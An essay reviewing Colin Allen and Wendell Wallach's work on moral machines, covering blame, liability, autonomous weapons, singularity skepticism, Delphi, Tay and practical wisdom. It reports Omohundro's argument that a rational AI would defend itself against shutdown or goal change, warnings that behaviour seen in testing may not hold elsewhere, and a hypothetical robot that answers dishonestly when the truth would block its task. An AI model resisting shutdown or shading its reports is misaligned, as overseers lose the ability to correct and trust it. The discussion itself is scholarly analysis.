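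In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) report a laboratory experiment which suggests that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), another experimental study of blame, predicts that shifting blame to artificial agents will become more common. So Allen and Wallach may be right about how people should assign blame but too hopeful about how they actually do. Allen suggested in 2010 that the odd phrase "artificial moral agent" might itself make users wary of overestimating machines, but he offered no evidence for this, and it seems doubtful that a phrase could have that effect.

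A better safeguard is to separate judging an act from blaming whoever did it. In the forum, the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo said we can call a robot soldier's use of disproportionate force bad, although blaming the robot would be meaningless. We judge what small children and animals do in roughly this way. Once we have judged that something has gone wrong, we can ask which people should answer for it.

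Allen and Wallach expected courts to work out the legal questions first and legislatures to follow. They predicted that companies would stress how hard it is to determine liability and would encourage no-fault insurance. They also thought companies might seek an independent legal status for their machines, like that of corporations, to limit the liability of makers and users. Machines could then legally count as agents long before they were intelligent enough to be agents, which is close to what the critics feared.

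Liability can also discourage companies from building machines that would save lives. Allen repeated an example from Peter Norvig of Google, in which robots drive half the cars on American highways and yearly deaths fall from about 42,000 to 31,000. Norvig asked whether the makers would get a reward or ten thousand lawsuits. If the cars people still drive account for 21,000 deaths, half the original number, the robotic cars account for the other 10,000. They would be less than half as deadly as the cars people drive, but their makers could still be sued over each of those deaths.

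### Appearances and responsible humans

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, warned in the forum that a robot with limited functional morality would often act unwisely, and that people who took it for a moral agent would trust it too much. He preferred to keep wise humans in control and to restrict machines to operational morality, as in a speed limiter or a device that stops a drunk person from driving.

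Allen replied that many machines already had no human supervising them. It is obvious who should supervise a self-driving car with a passenger in it, but less so for a driverless delivery van, and competition may eliminate systems that need paid supervisors. He also thought that fairly simple machines could sometimes do better than people, and mentioned software for choosing treatments for incapacitated patients. This counters the claim that machines will always do worse, but it barely addresses misplaced trust, which Allen suspected would cause less trouble than Coeckelbergh imagined. Years later, he told the Carnegie Council that some users of self-driving cars had died because they didn't understand what "self-driving" means.

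Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, wanted two firm rules: people should not build machines to which they would have moral obligations, and some human should always be legally and morally responsible for what a robot does. To satisfy the first rule, she suggested mass-producing robots' bodies and backing up what they learn, so that no robot becomes irreplaceable. She also referred Allen to the Principles of Robotics drawn up for a British research council, the EPSRC.

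Allen dismissed the first rule as a problem for science fiction, since for the next five or ten years there would be no machine that anyone should have qualms about switching off. He was scathing about the EPSRC principles. One allowed robots designed to kill "in the interests of national security", which he thought favoured those in power, and another required robots to be safe, which applies equally to toasters. But he didn't answer Bryson's second rule, which would require people to know who is responsible before they switch the robot on. That goes further than the contract killer argument, which only removes an excuse after the harm.

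### Whether to build them at all

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that none of the reasons people give for building AMAs is good enough. These reasons include that such machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm and earn public trust, and that building them would teach us about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins thought that a machine can avoid harming people by being safe, without moral reasoning. They wanted developers to stop work on commercial AMAs until somebody produced a better justification.

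Wallach and colleagues had described machine ethics as extending engineers' ordinary concern with safety to situations where the machine itself has to make moral decisions. On this view, a sensor that stops a robot from hitting Mrs Hale is a safety feature, but the robot would need more than a sensor to decide whether to respect her refusal. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that a nurse should make that decision. So the disagreement is partly about which jobs to give machines, and a better theory of moral agency wouldn't resolve it.

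The dispute is also about who has the burden of proof. Allen had told Jonathan Dancy in the forum that he would need a much more detailed case about the risks before giving up on limited moral machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins put the burden on the builders. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan later replied that, all things considered, there are strong reasons to keep developing AMAs responsibly. I don't think one answer fits every machine. A hospital that already uses a robot has good reason to make it more sensitive to harm, but that doesn't give another hospital a reason to buy one.

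Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, raised another difficulty with building such machines gradually. He noted that we take great care over children's moral development because we hope they will become full moral agents. He asked whether there would be a comparable account of moral education for a half-formed AMA, and found that the book didn't address this.

### Johnson and the sociotechnical system

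Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, thought machine ethicists were focused on the wrong thing. In a 2006 article, "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents", she accepted that computers are not neutral tools, because designers build purposes into them and users put those purposes into action. But a computer doesn't form its own intentions, so she considered it a moral entity and not a moral agent. To understand what someone has done with a computer, we have to consider the designer, the machine and the user together.

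Two years later she and Keith Miller argued that people partly choose how to describe such systems, and that describing a computer as an independent agent can make us lose sight of the people who build and use it. They wanted descriptions that keep the computer tied to those people. On this view, questions of responsibility should be about the sociotechnical system, meaning a machine together with the people, organisations and rules around it.

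Suppose Mrs Hale's robot now has all the moral sensitivity Allen could want. Mrs Hale refuses her tablet twice, and the robot stops offering it and calls the nurse. Nobody comes, because the hospital has left one nurse in charge of two wards at night, and she has silenced the robot's calls because most of them are about spilled water. The robot records a missed dose. At the end of the month the ward has missed its target for doses given, so the manager asks the supplier to let the robot offer each tablet a third time, and soon it is pressuring patients again.

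An engineer who examined only the robot would find it too persistent and retrain it, and the same thing would probably happen the following month. The hospital needs to change its staffing, alarms and target. The manager and the supplier also bear some responsibility for the pressure on Mrs Hale, although neither has met her.

Allen conceded that the book had not dealt with this. In the forum, he acknowledged a criticism from "several people", whom he didn't name, that he and Wallach had concentrated too much on giving machines new capacities and too little on designing the larger systems around them. He used the phrase "well-designed systems of human-machine interaction" in his essay partly to admit this. The phrase doesn't explain how to design such systems, and his later work on practical wisdom was an attempt to do more.

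*Moral Machines* illustrates the need for AMAs with the American power blackout of 2003, when software at power plants began shutdown procedures and left almost no time for people to intervene. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected to treating a power network and a service robot alike, because it is much easier to judge who is responsible for a single robot. By Johnson's argument, the single robot may only look easier, since Mrs Hale's robot also depends on a network of people.

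Still, the quality of a system's parts matters. At three in the morning, the robot may be the only thing in the room that can detect that Mrs Hale is unwell. Johnson's objection doesn't show that the robot's sensitivity to harm is worthless, only that improving the robot may achieve little if the hospital ignores what it detects. That is a serious limitation of a book about improving robots.

One difficulty with her approach is that the more people a system includes, the easier it is for each of them to blame someone else. Allen and Wallach had cited Helen Nissenbaum's work on this problem of "many hands", and recalled how much time and money it took to trace the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to small rubber seals. A hospital therefore has to decide in advance who answers for the alarms and who answers for the targets, or responsibility will be as scattered under the sociotechnical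 view as it was before.

Machines that learn after they leave the factory make responsibility harder to assign. Pagallo pointed out that two robots of the same model may behave quite differently after a few weeks with different owners, so responsibility shifts towards the people who train and manage them. A recorder could help establish what an owner had taught a machine. But Allen observed that such a "black box" in a self-driving car would probably upset privacy advocates, and he didn't expect people to agree easily on which values the whole system should protect.

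### Weapons

Weapons are built to harm, and the people they harm have usually not agreed to have them nearby. Allen and Wallach discussed such machines in "Framing Robot Arms Control" (2013). Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) summarise the argument in *Armed military robots*, the editorial to the same journal issue. Allen and Wallach thought that building machines that act ethically in war would be harder than its advocates acknowledged. They feared that some states would use autonomous weapons anyway, accepting the risk of unethical behaviour to gain a military advantage. They believed it would be best if machines never decided to start using lethal force.

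Allen usually argues that autonomous machines are coming and that the task is to make them better. Here, he and Wallach wanted governments to keep one kind of decision away from machines altogether. But they saw serious obstacles to a complete ban, starting with how to define autonomy.

Altmann and colleagues describe autonomous weapons as robots that, once launched, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that picks a target and gives its operator three seconds to cancel the attack seems to fall outside this definition because a person can intervene, even though an operator watching twenty drones would hardly ever do so in time. A ban that covered this drone would need to specify how much time and information a human decision requires, and states with such weapons would have good reason to dispute those requirements.

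Verification is no easier. An article in Communications of the ACM explains that inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but a lethal robot may differ from a harmless one by only a few lines of code. An army could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then remove that step the next day with a software update. The article adds that it is unclear whether an armed robot is a weapon or a platform that carries weapons, a distinction that many arms control treaties rely on. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) accepted that a clear line is difficult to draw and hold. It concluded that a ban needs strong compliance measures and a universal norm requiring a human decision each time.

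Allen and Wallach proposed a smaller first step, a US presidential executive order limiting when American autonomous weapons could initiate lethal action. They offered several versions and discussed the pros and cons of each. If other countries followed, the principle that lethal autonomous weapons are illegal might become established in international humanitarian law without a long treaty negotiation. They admitted that the plan centred on the United States and might not stop such weapons by itself.

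Wallach also argued for the plan on his own. In IEET's *Terminating the Terminator*, he urged President Obama to declare that attacks by fully autonomous weapons violate the law of war, and predicted that NATO would soon follow. By 2016, in The Fiscal Times' *Three Steps the U.S. Can Take to Stop Killer Robots*, he wanted the order to treat life-and-death decisions by machines as wrong in themselves, partly because using such machines would make it difficult or impossible to assign responsibility for a wrongful death. He also wanted the order to stress that anyone who designs a lethal robot is responsible for what it does, which would close the responsibility gap by decree.

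The proposal avoids a slow negotiation, but it gives up much of what a treaty could provide. A later president can revoke an executive order, and no other country has to obey it. The order wouldn't solve verification either, since rivals would still have to trust that American drones were waiting for human approval. The proposal also depended on American leadership, and the United States took a different course. According to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, by 2023 more than 70 countries considered a new treaty necessary and achievable, while the United States preferred voluntary commitments such as a code of conduct. In late 2026 no treaty on autonomous weapons was in force, and the expert group discussing them in Geneva under a UN weapons convention was due to report to that convention's review conference in November.

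## How did Allen's views change as AI advanced?

Between 2010 and 2022, Allen changed his mind about where people should put their effort. He had started by asking how engineers could give machines moral capacities, and he came to ask how the people who design, sell and use machines could become wise enough to handle them. His view of what machines might one day do hardly changed. He thought human-level AI was possible and probably a long way off.

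### Doubts about the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and then improve too fast for people to predict or understand. In "The Future of Moral Machines", published in the *New York Times* on Christmas Day 2011, Allen called himself "skeptical about the Singularity" (Moral Machines blog, *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes*, 2012). People who thought a singularity was near pointed out that computing power was doubling every 18 months. Allen thought they were assuming a lot, not least that intelligence is fundamentally computation. He added that making such machines friendly would also take considerable scientific progress.

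Allen and Wallach, in *Wise machines?* (2011), guessed that the singularity would come "well beyond our lifetimes", if it came at all. In an interview a year earlier, Allen had talked about his grandchildren or great-grandchildren living among fully capable robots. The two statements are compatible, since his great-grandchildren might be alive a century later. He also observed in the interview that AI researchers had spent over fifty years promising human equivalence within fifty years. He didn't know whether it would take fifty years, a hundred or forever.

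Allen preferred problems five to ten years away. One example in his *Times* essay is a car parked outside a bar. An engineer could put a breathalyser between the key and the ignition, but it would treat every driver over the limit alike. Allen imagined a car that could distinguish a driver who merely wants to get home from one who had a couple of drinks with dinner and now has a seriously ill four-year-old in the back seat. The car could estimate the risk of a crash from traffic conditions and actuarial tables, let the driver override the lock, and record that the driver had taken responsibility. Allen admitted that somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the child's illness against the risk to others on the road.

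Allen explained this preference in the online forum on the essay. He had been at a meeting where applied ethicists lamented that they had missed the problems of implanting many embryos at once while they were all thinking about human cloning. Those problems became notorious when an American woman had octuplets.

But even in the next ten years, AI advanced more than Allen expected. *Moral Machines* described the poor state of speech recognition, and Allen told the Carnegie Council he would not have predicted that Apple would put Siri on the iPhone within about 18 months of the book's publication. In the forum he used the board game Go as an example of subtle judgement, and called it an open question whether the AI methods then available could match the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players, in 2016.

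### Two replies to theorists of superintelligence

Allen set out his objections more fully in two commentaries for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 book edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. He wrote one with Wallach, in reply to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro had argued that a rational machine will tend to gather resources, defend itself and protect its goals, whatever they are, because almost any goal takes resources to achieve, and a machine can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. He thought even a robot built only to play chess would behave like a sociopath fixated on chess unless its designers were very careful.

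Allen and Wallach thought nobody knew enough to predict when computers would match the human brain. Even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, has genes for at least 80 kinds of potassium channel and perhaps a thousand receptors that scientists don't yet understand, so nobody can say how many computations its nervous system performs each second. They also argued that computing power wouldn't be enough, because intelligence depends on how the parts are arranged. IBM's Watson had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but Allen and Wallach wrote that it lacked the basic adaptive intelligence of a squirrel. They granted that Watson could do many things no squirrel can do, but said the same was true of a tractor.

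Allen and Wallach also accused Omohundro of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, called the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". This is the assumption that because a powerful machine could do something, such as bake a cheesecake the size of a city, it will. The accusation is a little unfair, because Omohundro did supply a motive. His robot takes resources because they help it win at chess. Allen and Wallach made a better point when they doubted that antisocial behaviour would benefit a machine, since even bacteria have evolved to cooperate. But bacteria cooperate with partners that have something to offer, and a machine far more powerful than the people around it might not need their cooperation.

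Allen wrote the other commentary alone, in response to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky warned that designers of a powerful AI could fail by choosing the wrong goal, or by building a system that works in testing and goes wrong elsewhere. An AI that learned to value human smiles, for example, might end up covering the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Allen thought these warnings could "hardly be faulted" but were about as practical as telling an investor to buy low and sell high. Yudkowsky cited nothing later than 2004 and jumped to a superhuman machine without explaining how engineers would build one. Allen wanted to know how they would get there, because a machine that reasons from explicit rules will go wrong differently from one that learns, and an AI descended from self-driving cars may have different dangers from one descended from military robots.

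He was right that the route matters, though the strongest systems of 2026 descend from programs that predict text, not from cars or weapons. Yudkowsky's second warning also applies to them, because their developers still can't be sure that good behaviour in training and testing will continue elsewhere.

### Delphi

In 2022 Allen evaluated Delphi, a machine that the Allen Institute for AI (named after Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen) had built to give moral verdicts. Colin Allen wrote a critique of it with Brett Karlan, a philosopher then working with him at Pittsburgh. He explained their objections on the Carnegie Council podcast, apparently in April 2022, since he mentions new models that Google and OpenAI released that month.

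Delphi was a transformer, the kind of neural network that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 and that learns patterns in text. Its makers trained it on data that was narrower than GPT-3's and, they hoped, cleaner. The data included people's judgements of described situations. A user could type in any situation, and Delphi would return one of twenty or thirty verdicts, such as "it's okay" or "it's wrong".

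Users soon found that a single word could make Delphi give a wrong judgement. It rated mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but rated genocide as acceptable if the description said that it would save enough people. Users also got it to produce racist and sexist answers. When Allen entered a description of the project itself, a system on the internet that gives moral judgements to ordinary users, Delphi rated it unacceptable. Within weeks its makers were adding disclaimers and requiring visitors to tick three boxes before using it.

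Allen thought Delphi's makers had repeated a known mistake. They had considered building a moral theory into the system but rejected the idea because philosophers had argued about such theories for centuries without settling anything. They concluded that the system had to learn from examples instead. Allen replied that he and his co-authors had been saying since 2000 that neither method would work alone, and that Delphi's makers had never considered combining the two.

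A hybrid might have judged the mashed potato case correctly by checking the verdict against a principle about harm, since mashing a potato hurts nobody. But applying that principle requires understanding the situation, and a network misled by the word "violently" might have got that wrong too. Later language models, which also learn mostly from examples, judge the case correctly. So Delphi failed partly because it understood too little, and Allen was too quick to blame its failure on the lack of a top-down component.

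### From moral machines to practical wisdom

Allen's complaint about Delphi's makers is harder to dismiss. He said anyone who knew the history of AI would be "flabbergasted" that they hadn't foreseen the problem. By then he was running the Machine Wisdom Project at Pittsburgh, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, to work out how people could get better at this kind of foresight.

Allen changed direction partly because Deborah Johnson objected that he and Wallach had neglected sociotechnical systems. He told the Carnegie Council that he had taken this objection more seriously than other criticisms, though he didn't go as far as she did. He had also noticed how much people adapt to machines without realising it. A friend had been playing an online Google game in which a neural network guesses what the player is drawing, and she was amazed that its guesses improved as she played.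 The network wasn't learning during the game, but it showed her drawings it had guessed correctly, and she had started to draw like them.

Allen's interest in wisdom predated the project. In *Wise machines?*, he and Wallach noted that Watson buzzed only when its confidence in an answer passed a set threshold, and that it was then wrong only 10 per cent of the time. They didn't count this as wisdom, because in research there is no quiz host who already knows the answer, and because a wise person can also tell when it is worth looking further. At the time, they were still asking whether engineers could build machines that communicate their own limits, and how teachers could educate wiser students.

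Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, focused on people. They described practical wisdom as having two main components. The first is enough breadth of knowledge, understanding and skill to make good judgements. The second is metacognitive awareness, or knowing one's own limits and those of the situation well enough to choose a sensible strategy. A professor who speaks with authority on subjects outside his field lacks both, even if he knows his own field well.

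Karlan and Allen sided with psychologists who break wisdom into parts that people can learn and researchers can measure, rather than with the many philosophers who treat it as an ideal that hardly anyone reaches. On the psychologists' view, someone might be wise about tennis and foolish about money. Karlan and Allen wanted decision-makers to consider the ethical effects of their actions, but didn't settle how much ethics belongs in the definition of wisdom.

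They then applied the idea to two weaknesses of neural networks, brittleness and opacity. A brittle network that recognises pandas may confidently label a panda a gibbon after someone alters the picture in ways people can't see. Networks are opaque because even their programmers usually can't tell what they have learned. Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application from a member of a minority. A wise loan officer knows that such systems can discriminate, and looks at the application again. Removing race from the data may not prevent discrimination, because the network can often reconstruct race from other information. An explanation would help only if it were at the right level, since nobody can use a live display of billions of changing numbers.

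Karlan and Allen thought users should also look for a system's limits somewhere safe before relying on it. They wanted engineers to provide places to practise, and programmers to test code in the conditions users will meet. They also wanted companies to stop advertising AI as "safe", because safety depends on how people use it. For example, a kidnapper could choose victims with a face-recognition program that has passed every test for bias. Honest advertising may reduce sales, so they thought regulators should require it. In *We're asking the wrong questions about AI*, a late 2022 feature in the University of Pittsburgh's Pittwire, Allen said Tesla had to persuade buyers that its cars were safe and persuade drivers that they were "not that safe".

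The paper contains little about moral machines. A footnote mentions that the design stage is also where engineers might build moral rules into an AI, and cites the "Prolegomena".

### Uber and Tay

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if it made a mistake. The car had been driving well, and the employee was mostly looking at her phone. A woman was crossing the road with her bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The software tried several times to classify what was ahead, but never recognised a pedestrian and never tried to avoid her. The employee swerved too late, and the car killed the woman.

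Karlan and Allen argue that much of the failure happened at the design stage, before the employee failed to watch the road. Uber's designers knew that software can't label every object correctly, and they could have foreseen that a person will get bored and complacent after hours without incident. American accident investigators also criticised the company's safety culture.

The case also shows a limit to training users. Allen has suggested that Tesla owners practise in simulators, as pilots do, on situations where the software is likely to fail. The Uber employee might have learned in a simulator that the car could miss a pedestrian, but she could have known this and still stopped paying attention by the third hour. Allen's suggestion to "throw a curveball from time to time", so that people notice how little they understand the system, seems more useful here. For instance, the car could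 occasionally simulate a fault and check how fast the supervisor reacts.

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to learn from its conversations with users. It soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Karlan and Allen acknowledge that users had told Tay to repeat many of the worst messages. They suggest that the designers may have lacked breadth, because they didn't know what people write on Twitter, or may have known but lacked the metacognitive awareness to consider what constant exposure to it would do to their chatbot.

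If both diagnoses fit, the theory doesn't identify what went wrong. Calling a decision unwise is easy once it has turned out badly, and Karlan and Allen concede that other approaches might lead to similar recommendations. They defend theirs as a unified account of why the recommendations make sense. A stronger defence would be an experiment in which some users practise finding a system's limits, others get ordinary instructions, and researchers compare their later decisions. Karlan and Allen ask psychologists to do such work but report none in the paper.

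### What 2026 has overtaken

Several things Allen said in 2022 about the limits of AI are no longer true. That spring he called GPT-3 "hopeless" at sustained writing. If you let it run, it rambled and contradicted itself without detecting the problem. The *Guardian* had published an article supposedly written by GPT-3, but people had assembled it from several attempts. Allen said GPT-3 couldn't have done that editing itself. He was right about GPT-3, but the models of 2026 draft, check and revise long documents and programs on their own.

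He also said that general intelligence would require staying on a task through interruptions, and noticing when an interruption matters to the task. He drew this idea from his research on human ancestors of two million years ago, who could apparently work at a task for hours. In 2022 he thought nobody knew how to build this ability fully into a machine. AI agents now often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

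In the Pittwire feature, Allen said that AI had "no capacity to detect inconsistencies" and no idea what it knows. The first claim is now false, since current models find errors in mathematical proofs, including their own. The second is partly right, because they still give some wrong answers with complete confidence. The prediction that the singularity is "well beyond our lifetimes" looks much riskier than it did in 2011, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

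If practical wisdom includes knowing a system's limits, and those limits move every few months, then what a user learned last year may be wrong. Anyone who memorised Allen's list in 2022 would now badly underestimate these systems. The advice to keep testing a system's limits has lasted much better than his descriptions of where they were.

His view that a moral machine needs more than examples has also held up fairly well. The AI company Anthropic, for instance, uses written principles as well as examples to train its language model, Claude. But training builds the principles into the same network as everything else the model learns, whereas Allen imagined explicit principles that are separate from a machine's trained reactions and correct them.

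A machine that has learned a principle may also fail to act on it. Mrs Hale's robot could agree that nobody should pressure a patient, then offer her the tablet a third time. Asking the robot for a moral verdict just before it acts might prevent this, much as Arkin's governor checks a military robot's actions. But the robot might answer differently if the right answer would stop it from finishing its task.
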